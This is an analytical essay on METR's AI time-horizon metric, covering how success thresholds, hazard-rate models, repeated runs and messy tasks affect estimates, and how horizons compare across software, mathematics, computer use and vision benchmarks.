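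Lewis also questions whether the two scales are independent evidence that progress sped up in 2024. The benchmarks released from that year on separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones, and many test the kind of reasoning that newer models are trained for. METR's HCAST tasks may likewise separate models more sharply than its very short tasks. Steady improvement could then look like a speed-up on both scales. Lewis calls his evidence far from conclusive, and the switch from very short tasks to HCAST can't easily explain the whole speed-up, because GPT-4's horizon was already well beyond the very short tasks in March 2023, yet METR measured faster growth from 2024 than from 2023.

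### Is one dimension enough?

The claim that AI results fall along a single line from weak to strong is separate from the claim that human time marks positions on that line. AI difficulty could be one-dimensional even on tasks where human time had no predictive value. In that case, a score like the ECI would work but a time horizon would not.

Benchmark results strongly support the single line. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 within a category and still 0.68 across categories. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analyzed more than 4,000 models on a public leaderboard and concluded that benchmarks are more closely related than current reporting implies.

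Part of this agreement arises because models improve over time. A model from 2026 beats one from 2023 at almost everything, so any two benchmarks that include both will tend to agree. Epoch AI gives this as a reason for some of the high correlations, including those with METR's horizons. High agreement across several years doesn't show that one score can be used to distinguish between models released in the same month.

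The remaining differences follow a pattern. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for the weighted sums of benchmark scores that capture the most variation. The first sum, which gives positive weight to all the main benchmarks, captured about half of the variation. The second, which was of borderline statistical significance, separated models that are good at acting on a computer but worse at vision and advanced mathematics from models with the opposite profile. Claude models scored highest on it. Ho and colleagues found the same pattern in their prediction errors. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse than predicted on one that uses images.

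Epoch AI offers two explanations for the dominant first dimension. A single underlying ability may improve performance on everything, or developers may be improving many separate abilities at the same time because customers want them all. Both would produce nearly the same table of scores, but if the abilities are separate, a longer time horizon on software tasks predicts progress in other areas only while developers keep investing in those areas too.

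METR's own data are roughly one-dimensional, but Nguyen and Fithian assumed this without testing it. They report that repeated runs of one system on one task agree more often than the standard fit predicts. They also say ability and difficulty don't completely describe how a system and a task interact, so some systems evidently suit some tasks better than others.

More fits of this kind on METR's suite can't reveal abilities that its tasks don't require. If no task involves persuading a client or noticing that the instructions are wrong, the data won't reflect weakness at such work, so a fit can't identify it as a second dimension.

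## Repeated runs and failure models: how the success threshold changes the result

METR's headline horizons use a success threshold of 50%, mainly because that is the easiest point on the success curve to estimate. Many users need an AI system to succeed far more often than that, and a system's horizon is much shorter at a higher threshold. In August 2025, METR used the same runs to estimate GPT-5's 50% horizon at 137 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes.

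### From 50% to 99% on one curve

GPT-5's time horizons of 137 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80% determine the slope of its success curve. The log-odds of success are 0 at 50% and ln 4, or about 1.39, at 80%. Going from 137 minutes to 25 takes about 2.45 halvings, so the slope b, the increase in log-odds per halving of human time, is 1.39 ÷ 2.45, or about 0.565.

At 99% success, the log-odds are ln 99, or about 4.6. Reaching that takes 4.6 ÷ 0.565, or about 8.1, halvings of the 137-minute task length. If the curve is right, GPT-5 is therefore 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person about 30 seconds or less.

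Epoch AI made the same kind of extrapolation for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and got an hour at 50%, 15 minutes at 80% and less than a minute at 99%. On that model's curve, the odds of success are inversely proportional to task length, so making tasks four times shorter makes the odds four times better. A 99% success rate, or odds of 99 to 1, therefore requires tasks about 100 times shorter than a 50% rate does. GPT-5's curve is shallower, so its tasks have to be about 280 times shorter for the same improvement.

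Even the 80% horizon is less reliable than the 50% one. METR's formula has two adjustable numbers per system, so it can't fit the top and bottom of the curve separately. If a system gets better at long tasks it used to pass 20% of the time, the fitted curve becomes shallower, and the 80% horizon can fall even though the system hasn't become worse at any task. One of the measure's main authors wrote in METR's January note that the 80% horizon began as "kind of an afterthought".

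Errors in the recorded human times tend to lengthen the strongest systems' 50% horizons but shorten 80% horizons. The 80% horizons shorten because a task that takes humans longer than its recorded time produces failures where the curve should show successes. METR estimates that correcting for this would raise 80% horizons by perhaps 20%, though it can't rule out anything from zero to 50%. For Claude Opus 4.6, correction raises the 80% horizon from about 70 minutes to 76 and lowers the 50% horizon to 7 hours 38 minutes, so the 50% horizon is six times as long as the 80% horizon instead of ten times. Published figures therefore probably exaggerate how much recent systems' horizons shrink when the success threshold rises from 50% to 80%.

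### When the order of two systems changes

Two systems with different slopes can swap places when the threshold changes. Suppose system A has a 50% horizon of 120 minutes and a slope of 0.5, while system B has a 50% horizon of 90 minutes and a slope of 0.8:

| Success threshold | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 120 minutes | 90 minutes |
| 80% | 18 minutes | 27 minutes |
| 99% | 12 seconds | 100 seconds |

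The curves cross at about 56 minutes, where both systems succeed 63% of the time. B is ahead at thresholds above 63%, and A is ahead at thresholds below it. B is the better choice for half-hour jobs, passing 78% of them compared with A's 73%. A is the better choice for four-hour jobs, passing 38% compared with B's 24%.

Real systems show the same pattern. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, fitted METR's newer data again with slightly different methods. The fitted slopes imply these 80% horizons:

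| System | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 218 minutes | 55 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 241 minutes | 42 minutes |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 336 minutes | 68 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 664 minutes | 68 minutes |

GPT-5 has a longer time horizon than Gemini 3 Pro at 50% success but a shorter one at 80%. Opus 4.6's 50% horizon is nearly twice that of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but their 80% horizons are the same.

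These reversals may be mostly noise. They disappear in the METR fit that predicts best, which gives all systems the same slope, so there is probably too little data to estimate each system's slope well. We therefore have little reason to believe that Gemini 3 Pro is more reliable than GPT-5 on short tasks, or that Opus 4.6 has made no progress at the 80% level.

### A half-life for AI agents

METR's curve is only one way to connect a 50% horizon with horizons at other thresholds. In his May 2025 paper, Ord proposed a simpler one, based on the hazard rate: the chance of failing in the next stretch of a task, given no failure so far. If the hazard rate is constant, success declines with task length in the same way that a radioactive substance decays:

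success rate = 2^(−t/T50)

Here t is the task's human time and T50 is the system's 50% horizon, which becomes its half-life.

Ord assumes that a long task is a series of steps and that failing any one of them means failing the whole task. An agent that can do one day's work therefore can't be relied on to do two. If it has a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work and Tuesday's is equally risky, it has a 25% chance of getting through both days. In general, doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. How we divide the task doesn't matter, since six 10-minute steps carry the same total risk as one 60-minute step.

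The model also needs only one fitted parameter per system, while METR's curve needs two. It accounts for the nearly identical doubling times of the 50% and 80% horizons in METR's original data, which were 212 and 213 days. If the hazard rate halves every seven months, the horizon at every success threshold doubles every seven months.

With a constant hazard rate, the 80% horizon is always about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, this predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, fairly close to METR's estimate of 15. For GPT-5, it predicts 44 minutes, much further from METR's 25. It also predicts a 99% horizon of about 2 minutes for GPT-5, four times as long as METR's curve implies.

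Ord presented the constant rate as a rough starting point and asked for a formal comparison with other curves. He thought a good fit would suggest that AI agents rarely recover from their mistakes, because an agent that could repair an early error would not fail the whole task over one bad step.

### A hazard rate that falls

The analysis that led Ord to give up the constant rate in February 2026 used a more flexible formula, the Weibull curve:

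success rate = 2^(−(t/T50)ᵏ)

The hazard rate falls as the task goes on if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. When k is 1, the formula is the half-life model, so it was bound to fit at least as well as that model. Ord was instead persuaded by k being significantly below 1 for every AI system, typically around the 0.6 mentioned earlier.

These are the horizons that each curve gives for a system with GPT-5's 50% horizon of 137 minutes:

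| Success threshold | METR's curve | Constant hazard rate | Falling hazard rate (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 25 minutes | 44 minutes | 21 minutes |
| 90% | 9 minutes | 21 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 95% | 4 minutes | 10 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 99% | 29 seconds | 2 minutes | 7 seconds |

The curves give the same horizon at a 50% success threshold, but at 99% the longest horizon is about 17 times the shortest. They also differ on tasks much longer than the 50% horizon. For an eight-hour task, the chance of success is 9% with a constant failure rate, 23% with a falling rate, and 26% with METR's curve.

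The choice of curve also affects forecasts of when AI will become reliable. If the ratios in the table hold and horizons double every 3.6 months, the 99% horizon will reach any given length later than the 50% horizon does, by 22 months under the constant-rate model, 29 months under METR's curve and 37 months under the falling-rate model.

Ord reports an even larger gap between METR's curve and the Weibull curve, which gives a 99% horizon 20 times shorter. The two curves fit the available data about equally well. He slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before considering the data, but he concludes that horizons at 99% are "deeply uncertain".

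### Different tasks can look like falling risk

The hazard rate may fall because an agent rarely goes wrong once it has understood the problem. But a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same success curve, as can a mixture of people with different abilities.

Suppose half the tasks of every length are hard and half are easy. An AI system has a half-life of 20 minutes on the hard ones and ten hours on the easy ones, and its hazard rate stays constant during each task.

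| Task length | Hard tasks | Easy tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 50% | 98% | 74% |
| 2 hours | 2% | 87% | 44% |
| 4 hours | 0% | 76% | 38% |
| 8 hours | 0% | 57% | 29% |

Between two and four hours, overall success falls only from 44% to 38%. The agent already fails nearly all the hard tasks at two hours, so making tasks longer affects only its success on the easy ones. From the last column alone, we might wrongly conclude that the agent becomes much more reliable after two hours.

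Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his first paper. In November 2026 Zhao proved that whenever a system's 80% horizon on METR's curve is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon, a mixture of tasks with constant hazard rates can produce exactly the same curve. GPT-5 meets this condition, with an 80% horizon of 25 minutes and a 50% horizon of 137 minutes, so its curve is compatible with a hazard rate that falls, stays constant or rises during each task. Measuring the curve more precisely wouldn't show which of these happens.

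Zhao also simulated an AI system whose hazard rate was constant within each task, using tasks of varying difficulty. Fitting a Weibull curve to the simulated results gave a k of 0.53, close to the values that had changed Ord's mind. Those values are therefore poor evidence that agents become less likely to fail as they work.

### What a second run adds

Running the same task twice can provide the missing information. Suppose an agent attempts a two-hour task twice, starting afresh each time. If its hazard rate is constant, the two runs carry the same risk as one four-hour run, so the share of two-hour tasks it passes twice should equal the share of four-hour tasks it passes once. In the invented example, both are 38%.

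If the hazard rate falls during a task, failure is less likely in the second half of a four-hour run than in a new two-hour run. Passing a two-hour task twice is then harder than passing a four-hour task once, and about as hard as passing a single task of, say, five or six hours. If the hazard rate rises, the comparable single task is shorter than four hours. The comparison still holds when tasks differ in difficulty, as long as the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length.

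Zhao applied this test to METR's records of individual runs. For GPT-5 on the newer suite, passing a two-hour task twice was about as likely as passing a task of 2 hours 45 minutes once, which points to a rising hazard rate. The result was similar for other leading systems, and the 95% interval for nine out of ten of them on that suite excluded both a constant and a falling rate. None of the more than 600 combinations of AI system and method of analysis gave clear evidence of a falling rate.

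The evidence for a rising rate is much weaker than the case against Ord's inference. Two runs launched together might both fail because of the same broken server, and the extra agreement between them would look like a rising rate, so Zhao compared runs from different batches. All five leading systems on the original suite still showed a rising rate, but only three of the five that could be tested on the newer suite did. When Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed on people, none of the ten leading systems on the newer suite clearly showed a rising rate.

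The test also assumes that a two-hour task is like the first two hours of a four-hour task. If longer tasks require harder thinking at every step, failure will become more likely with length even if an agent's risk of failing never rises while it works. To tell whether agents' errors build up as they work or longer tasks are harder throughout, researchers would need to run agents on several lengths of the same task, for example by stopping a long project at successive milestones. METR's suite has no such tasks, so its data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

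### What "succeeds half the time" means

Repeated runs of an AI system on the same task agree far more often than they would if the runs were independent. Nguyen and Fithian found that in METR's newer data, the system either passed every run or failed every run in 83% of all system-task pairs. Based on their fitted curve, the expected figure for independent runs is about 60%, which is already high because many tasks are far too easy or far too hard for a given system.

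The contrast is sharper for tasks close to a system's horizon. If each run were a coin flip, six runs of a task would all have the same result only 3% of the time. For GPT-5 on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, all runs had the same result on about two thirds of the tasks, split evenly between passes and failures.

This changes what we can expect from a second attempt. Suppose GPT-5 passes half its runs on the remaining third of tasks. It then passes half of all first attempts, the same rate as coin flips. But its chance of passing a task on the second attempt is 83% if it passed the first time and only 17% if it failed. Allowing three attempts raises the share of tasks with at least one success from 50% to about 63%, whereas independent coin flips would raise it to 88%.

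Retrying is therefore less useful than the 50% figure suggests, but success on a familiar task is more dependable. A company that gives an AI the same two-hour job every week can find out whether the AI nearly always succeeds at it, while a company with a new job each time has closer to even odds of success.

Zhao cites another analysis of METR's data that required a system to succeed on all four of four runs of a task. The horizon at which a system had a 50% chance of doing so was only about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. If the runs were independent, it would have been nearly eight times shorter, assuming GPT-5's slope. Much of what looks like unreliability on METR's curve is therefore consistent failure on particular tasks.

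This agreement also limits how much researchers can learn from running the same tasks more often. Nguyen and Fithian's preferred method gives less weight to each additional run of the same system on the same task, because most of the information it adds is redundant. Measuring very high reliability requires many different tasks.

### Why nobody has measured a 99% horizon

In its January 2026 note, METR estimated that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task lengths. A system that fails 1% of tasks has a 74% chance of passing 30 in a row but only a 5% chance of passing 300, so a perfect score on 30 provides little evidence about whether a system is 99% reliable. METR's newer suite has fewer tasks in total than the estimate requires for a single band.

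The tasks also have to vary in the ways that real work does. If 300 tasks all test similar skills, a system might pass every one and still fail at real work that requires other skills.

Faulty tasks are an equally serious problem. If 2% of the tasks have wrong answers or broken scoring programs, even a perfect system will score only 98%. Success rates will then fall short of 99% at every task length, so every system's 99% horizon will be zero. METR therefore wants the share of faulty tasks to be far below 1%. A few faulty tasks barely change a 50% horizon, which is the task length at which half the runs succeed.

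Measuring a horizon at a very high threshold also requires very short tasks. On the three curves above, GPT-5's 99% horizon is between 7 seconds and 2 minutes. METR says such tasks are harder to design and reliable human times for them are harder to get.

Extending Zhao's fits to 99% success gives implausible horizons of about 2 minutes 15 seconds for Gemini 3 Pro, 44 seconds for GPT-5 and 20 seconds for Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 has by far the longest 50% horizon of the three, so it seems unlikely to be the least reliable on simple work. Its short 99% horizon may instead reflect occasional failures on easy tasks, which can flatten METR's curve.

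The curve might also have a ceiling. In one of its alternative fits, METR assumed that AI systems fail at least 0.5% of the time even on trivial tasks, partly because some research on human reliability finds failure rates of 0.5–1%. Under that assumption, a system's success rate could never exceed 99.5%, so it would have no 99.9% horizon, however short the tasks were.

METR expects horizons at higher thresholds to follow trends similar to the 50% and 80% trends. That is a reasonable guess, but those two trends support it only weakly because METR reads both from the same curves. If developers improve performance on long tasks without removing rare failures on short ones, the 50% horizon could keep doubling while the 99% horizon barely moves.

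### Which uses need high reliability

The right success threshold depends largely on how much work it takes to find and fix a failure. Suppose a job takes a person two hours, an AI succeeds on half of its attempts, and checking each result takes 20 minutes. If the person checks every result and redoes the failed jobs, they spend an average of 80 minutes per job. The AI saves them 40 minutes per job despite failing half the time, but it would save nothing if each check took an hour.

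In software with good automatic tests, failures are usually easy to catch before they do harm, so a 50% horizon can be a useful guide. In some other work, checking the result means doing most of the job again, or a failure does harm before anyone notices it. METR says in its January note that some tasks like these need a success rate of at least 98% to be worth automating. Epoch AI suggests that real tasks often require 95% or more and gives self-driving cars as the classic example, though it doesn't claim to know the right figure for work in general.

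Long chains of automated work need high reliability too. If an AI system handles 100 steps in a row, each with an independent 99% chance of success, and nobody checks the steps, it completes the chain only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it completes the chain 90% of the time.

An 80% threshold is a common compromise between these extremes. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses it to compare estimates based on METR's chart with OpenAI's and Google's records of their own AI use. The companies' records give much shorter horizons. Even at 80%, a system fails one attempt in five, so a company still needs a way to catch the failures.

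## The same method in mathematics, science, vision and computer use

METR's software and research tasks don't measure AI's time horizons in other kinds of work, so its July 2025 follow-up, *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, applied the same method to existing benchmarks in mathematics, science, video and computer use (operating ordinary programs and websites). The best models had horizons of roughly one to three hours in mathematics and science, similar to those in software, but only a minute or two in computer use.

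### Horizons from published scores

METR ran almost no new tests for the study. It chose nine benchmarks that had some data on how long the tasks take humans, and for which many leading models already had published scores. Where results were available for each question, or separately for easy, medium and hard ones, METR fitted a success curve much as before, adjusting for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions.

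Often METR had only one overall score per model, which isn't enough to determine both the horizon and the slope of the curve, so it assumed a slope of 0.6, the average on its own suite, and searched for the horizon that would produce the score. Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of 1-minute, 4-minute and 16-minute tasks, and a model scores 50%. With a 4-minute horizon and a slope of 0.6, the model would pass 77%, 50% and 23% of the tasks in the three groups, which averages 50%, so METR would report a horizon of 4 minutes.

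On METR's own suite, this shortcut's horizons were usually within 25% of the full method's and always within a factor of two. The shortcut works less well when the true slope is far from 0.6. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems, the true slope is much steeper, so the shortcut made horizons appear to grow faster than they did. If the log-odds of success rise by 1.2, the horizon doubles once with a slope of 1.2 but twice with a slope of 0.6. The computer-use benchmark OSWorld had only overall scores, so its horizons depend on the assumed slope.

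### Where the human times came from

The human times are much rougher than those from METR's timing experiments:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Source of human time |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition problems at five levels of difficulty | A METR researcher timed himself, getting 24 of 28 right |
| Mock AIME | Practice versions of a hard US mathematics exam | Assumptions about how students divide 180 minutes among 15 questions |
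| GPQA Diamond | Advanced science questions | Average of two experts' times, supplied with the benchmark |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming-contest problems | The same researcher's usual times when practicing for interviews: 8, 20 or 40 minutes |
| OSWorld | Desktop tasks, seen through screenshots | Length of recorded demonstrations |
| WebArena | Tasks on websites, with the page's code as input | Published recordings of people |
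| Video-MME | Questions about videos | Length of the video |

For MATH, Mock AIME and OSWorld, METR also divided the average human time by the human success rate. This gives the expected total time if people tried the task one after another until someone succeeded. People succeeded at 72% of OSWorld tasks, so this raised the time estimate for each of them by 38%.

The adjustment has a far larger effect on Mock AIME. METR assumed that the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest, or about 24 minutes compared with 5. It also assumed that a strong student gets the first question right 98% of the time and the last one 10% of the time. Dividing the times by these rates raises the last question's time to about four hours, roughly 50 times that of the first. Most of that range comes from assumed success rates, not from time anyone spent. A horizon of an hour or two on Mock AIME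 therefore partly reflects how few students can solve a problem, which METR tries to keep out of its software horizons.

### Levels and growth rates in 2025

In mathematics, science questions and software, the best models had 50% horizons of about 50 to 200 minutes, and these horizons were doubling every two to six months. Horizons on METR's suite grew at a rate in the middle of this range, so its software results were not unusual among mostly text-based benchmarks.

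Horizons on OSWorld and WebArena were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. A gap that size is five to seven doublings, or about two years of progress if horizons double every four months. METR likewise described computer use as about two years behind. (Driving, which a later section covers, improved much more slowly.)

Inaccurate mouse clicks may explain part of the gap. OSWorld reports them in more than 75% of the 550 failed attempts it examined. The models often planned the right steps and then missed the button. But models working on WebArena can read a page's code instead of looking at a picture of it, and their horizons there were also short.

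### Why video failed the check

A time horizon makes sense only if models do worse on tasks that take people longer. METR excluded a benchmark from its main analysis if, for more than half the models, doubling a task's length raised the odds of failure by less than 28% (a slope below 0.25).

When the slope is very shallow, a small change in score produces a large change in the horizon. Suppose a model's success rate on one-minute tasks rises from 55% to 70%. Its horizon roughly doubles if the slope is 0.6, but grows 88-fold if the slope is 0.1.

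Video-MME failed the check. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 Google model, answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. That is a slope of only about 0.15. Extending the curve gives a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, far beyond the longest videos in the benchmark.

Long videos might be easy only because most of the footage is irrelevant to the question. To test this, METR ran GPT-4o-mini on the 3,000 questions of CG-Bench, which marks the relevant segments. Each doubling of relevant footage lowered the success rate by about 0.9 percentage points, and the 95% interval included zero. METR suspects that questions about long videos take no more steps than questions about short ones, since both require finding a few moments and comparing them.

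The result shows that video length is a bad measure of difficulty. It doesn't show that human time is also a bad measure, because a person can skip through an hour-long video and answer a question in much less than an hour. METR couldn't find data on how long people take to answer, so the relation between human time and AI success on video questions remains untested.

Price also failed as a stand-in for human completion time. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, the success rate of OpenAI's o1 had no significant relation to what a job paid, though better-paid jobs should take longer. A METR researcher wrote in January 2026 that they still didn't know why.

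A benchmark can also pass the check for weak models but fail it for strong ones. On GPQA Diamond, questions that take people longer seemed clearly harder for GPT-4 Turbo but barely harder for the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. As a model approaches a perfect score, its few remaining errors may come from faulty answer keys as much as from long questions. METR left such models out of its trend, so the science horizons of the best 2025 models are especially uncertain.

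### Mathematics and science since then

If a horizon of 100 minutes in March 2025 had kept doubling every three to six months, it would have reached between 17 and 170 hours by November 2026. None of the contest or exam questions in METR's study takes people nearly that long, so we can't use those benchmarks to check whether this happened. METR named FrontierMath, a much harder set of problems, as a possible replacement, but it had no data on how long the problems take people.

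The most impressive recent results can't be placed on this scale. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the company's new models solved two open problems in black-hole physics and took 30 hours to formalize the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means writing it so that a computer can check every step. Those 30 hours are the AI's working time, whereas a horizon is measured in human time. The black-hole problems had no human completion time because nobody had solved them, and an expert would have had little basis for estimating one.

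### Computer use since then

AI has largely mastered the short computer tasks in OSWorld. In spring 2025, the median task took people 112 seconds. People scored about 72%, while the best AI system scored a little over 40%, as Epoch AI noted at the time. By August 2026, the best agent scored 90.2% and Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0% on the current version, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026).

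The research group XLANG Lab then built a much harder benchmark, described in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026). Its 108 tasks take people a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the AI has to file a travel expense claim. It has to read the company's rules, find receipts in an email account, match them to bank charges, deal with a new email that arrives halfway through and ask the user about an inconsistency. Claude Opus 4.8, the best model in the original tests, completed 20.6% of the tasks. Its partial score, which gives credit for each of the 27 or so checkpoints in a typical task, was 54.8%.

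Companies often quote the partial score. OpenAI reports 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, which took about 40 minutes per task. Steel.dev, which collects published results, lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 77.9% on partial credit but 41.7% on full completion, in a run with modified tasks and grading. Epoch AI charts full completion, which is the better figure to compare with METR's horizons because METR counts each attempt as a pass or a fail.

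Combining the two benchmarks gives a crude estimate of the computer-use horizon. Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on the first OSWorld, where tasks take people about two minutes, and 20.6% on the second. If every task had the median length of its benchmark, the slope would be about 0.53, close to the 0.6 METR assumed, and Opus 4.8 would have a horizon of about 17 minutes. With the same slope, Fable 5.1's score of 41.7% on the second benchmark implies a horizon of about an hour.

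An hour is about one-fortieth of the working week reported for the best models on software. The estimate also implies that computer-use horizons have doubled every three to four months since March 2025, about as fast as software horizons. It could easily be off by a factor of two or more, because Fable 5.1's run used modified grading and the two benchmarks differ in more than task length. METR warns about estimating a slope from two separate benchmarks.

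Results within the second benchmark are less tidy. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of tasks that take people less than 45 minutes, under 10% of those that take 137 to 163 minutes, and none of the longer ones. Human time therefore does predict success to some extent. Yet when *OSWorld 2.0* sorted tasks by the average partial score of five models, only 11% of those that take people under half an hour were easy for AI, and 44% were hard. (The published percentages fit a split of 9 short tasks, 61 medium ones and 38 long ones, so the 11% may be a single task.)

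Longer tasks are harder for AI on average, but some of the short ones are also hard because they need quick reactions or good eyesight. In one, a pop-up advertisement drifts across a booking page. A person closes it without thinking. The AI looks at a screenshot, works out where the close button is and clicks there, but by then the button has moved. AI systems also struggle to check by eye whether an edited video looks right. XLANG Lab concludes that time-horizon trends from software carry over only partially to computer use, which seems fair.

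### Quick for people, hard for AI

A task's difficulty for a model depends on more than how long it takes a person, so a model that can do a week of programming may still fail a picture puzzle that takes a person ten seconds. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people. One question shows a photograph of coffee mugs and asks how many in the foreground have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less on visual questions than on text.

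Each group of four questions is based on a question that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries. The top five models still answered 96–98% correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required correct answers on repeated tries at all four related questions, those models succeeded on an average of 85.8% of the groups. Four tries at each of four questions make 16 attempts. If each attempt had an independent 97% chance of success, a model would get all 16 right only 61% of the time, so the errors must be concentrated on particular questions, as they are on METR's tasks.

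Errors this rare barely change a 50% horizon, but a model that misses 2–4% of ten-second questions isn't 99% reliable even at ten seconds.

On some other visual benchmarks, models fail often enough for the failures to show up even in a 50% horizon. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) used 522 questions about what people infer from a scene at a glance, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones or why someone has stopped running after a bus. People got 93.1% right, while GPT-6 Astra, the best of 25 models, got 53.6%.

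Guo and colleagues sorted 8,573 wrong answers by cause. Misreading what was visible caused 53%, failing to infer something that wasn't shown caused 41%, and faulty logic caused only 5%. More reasoning didn't reliably help. On questions about what had happened before the scene, GPT-6 Astra's score fell from 64% to 50% when its effort setting went up from high to extra high. Running models as agents with tools raised every model's score on a subset of 388 questions, but the best score was only 59.3%. Mistakes about depth hardly declined, since zooming in on a flat picture doesn't show which object is closer.

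Guo and colleagues didn't report how long people took to answer the questions. If a typical question takes a person 30 seconds, GPT-6 Astra's horizon on these questions is also around 30 seconds, because it answers about half of them correctly. That would be nearly 5,000 times shorter than its horizon of around 40 hours on software.

*An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) uses tasks that require looking around an image repeatedly, such as counting tangled loops. Three people averaged 96.1%. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6% and failed every question in 11 of the 17 task types.

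Claude Fable 5 took three of these visual tests:

| Test | People | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld, tasks of about two minutes | 72% | 86.0% |
| Inferring things from a scene at a glance | 93.1% | 34.5% |
| Scanning and counting | 96.1% | 3.5% |

The human figure for OSWorld comes from the original version, and the model's figure comes from the current one. Of the three tests, Fable 5 did best on the one whose tasks probably take people the longest. Human completion time would therefore probably rank the tests in the wrong order of difficulty for AI, and even "vision" is too broad a domain for a single time horizon.

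### Slow for people, quick for AI

Searching long texts shows the opposite mismatch. Epoch AI pointed out that in 2025, AI systems could already find information in texts that take people days to read. Their time horizons on software tasks were then under two hours. At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 670 hours, or four months of full-time work, to read ten million words.

METR excludes tasks that many people could easily split up, which rules out this kind of search. This removes a large class of work in which human time greatly overstates the difficulty for AI. Human time predicts AI success on METR's suite partly because METR chose tasks for which human time is a reasonable measure of difficulty.

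Epoch AI cites a calculation by Tamay Besiroglu in which chess programs of the early 1990s already had horizons of hours or days, and today's have horizons of decades. The conversion from playing strength to human time is speculative, and nobody knows how well a person would play with decades to think. Still, computers surpassed people at chess in 1997, at Go in 2016 and at poker in 2017–2019, so even among popular games the dates span about 20 years.

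### Similar growth, different levels

These results show that no single horizon applies to all cognitive work. In 2025, the horizon was two hours in software but a minute or two in computer use, and the gap was probably still around 40-fold in late 2026. On some visual questions, the gap may be in the thousands.

The evidence for a shared growth rate is better, but growth rates described as "similar" can differ widely. A horizon that doubles every two months grows 4,096-fold in two years, while one that doubles every six months grows 16-fold. Even doubling times of three and four months would change the ratio between two domains by a factor of four over the same period. Dividing the software horizon by 40 to estimate the computer-use horizon might therefore work this year but be badly wrong in 2028.

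Growth may also look more uniform than it is because the benchmarks, like METR's own tasks, may favor skills that AI was about to acquire. Computer use was the only cognitive domain in the study with very short horizons, so we can't tell whether weak domains usually catch up, keep pace or stall. The study also included almost none of the skills that matter in management and nursing, which METR identifies as the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

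A short horizon, as in computer use, can still be useful. It lets people roughly guess whether an AI will complete a task from how long the task takes a person, and they can track how the horizon grows. Where longer tasks are no harder for AI, as with video length, METR suggests reporting the percentage score instead.

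## Controlled comparisons of tidy and messy tasks

METR describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than paid work. Each comes with full instructions and a program that grades the result. A programmer at a company may instead start from a vague request, work on code that colleagues are changing at the same time, and have to satisfy a reviewer. If AI systems cope badly with this messiness, horizons measured on clean tasks overstate what the systems can do at work and may rank them in the wrong order.

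Two kinds of comparison help isolate the effect. One is between tidy and messy tasks that take people equally long. The other keeps the task and the AI's solution the same but replaces the grading program with a human reviewer.

### Messier tasks of the same length

Kwa and colleagues scored the 104 HCAST and RE-Bench tasks in METR's original suite for messiness, using 16 features that distinguish hard real-world work from test tasks. These include limited resources, a novel situation and an environment that changes while the AI works. Among tasks that take people the same time, AI systems did worse on those with higher messiness scores.

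Success rose at a similar rate over time on the tidier and the messier tasks, with no sign of a plateau on the messier ones. If messiness were a barrier that newer models couldn't overcome, success on the messier tasks should have stalled while success on the tidier ones kept rising.

The comparison covers only a few years. GPT-3 failed every HCAST and RE-Bench task, and the researchers assumed GPT-2 would too, so the two groups could diverge only with later models, and the data end in early 2025.

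The range of messiness is also narrow, so the messier tasks are messy only relative to the rest of a tidy suite. A program grades every task, and no task involves working with or competing against other agents. Both features were on the list, but the comparison can't measure their effects because they never vary. Few tasks require careful use of a limited resource, and very few penalize a single mistake, partly because such tasks would make it more expensive to collect successful human attempts.

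Witkin cites METR's own list of these differences to argue that many of the tasks are "extremely unrealistic" and that people read too much into the results. The differences limit how far the results apply, as Kwa and colleagues acknowledge, but showing that progress is slower on realistic work would require measurements on more realistic tasks.

Human times may also be less accurate for messy tasks. Ignoring failed human attempts makes recorded times too short, and the error will be larger for messy tasks if people fail them more often. In that case, AI systems would fail more often on messy tasks partly because those tasks take people longer than METR recorded.

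Transcripts of AI attempts suggest that missing feedback is a large part of the problem. Two of the hardest tasks for their length required the AI to work out a hidden function when each test of a guess used substantial resources. Without unit tests or another easy way to check, the models often couldn't tell whether their answer was right.

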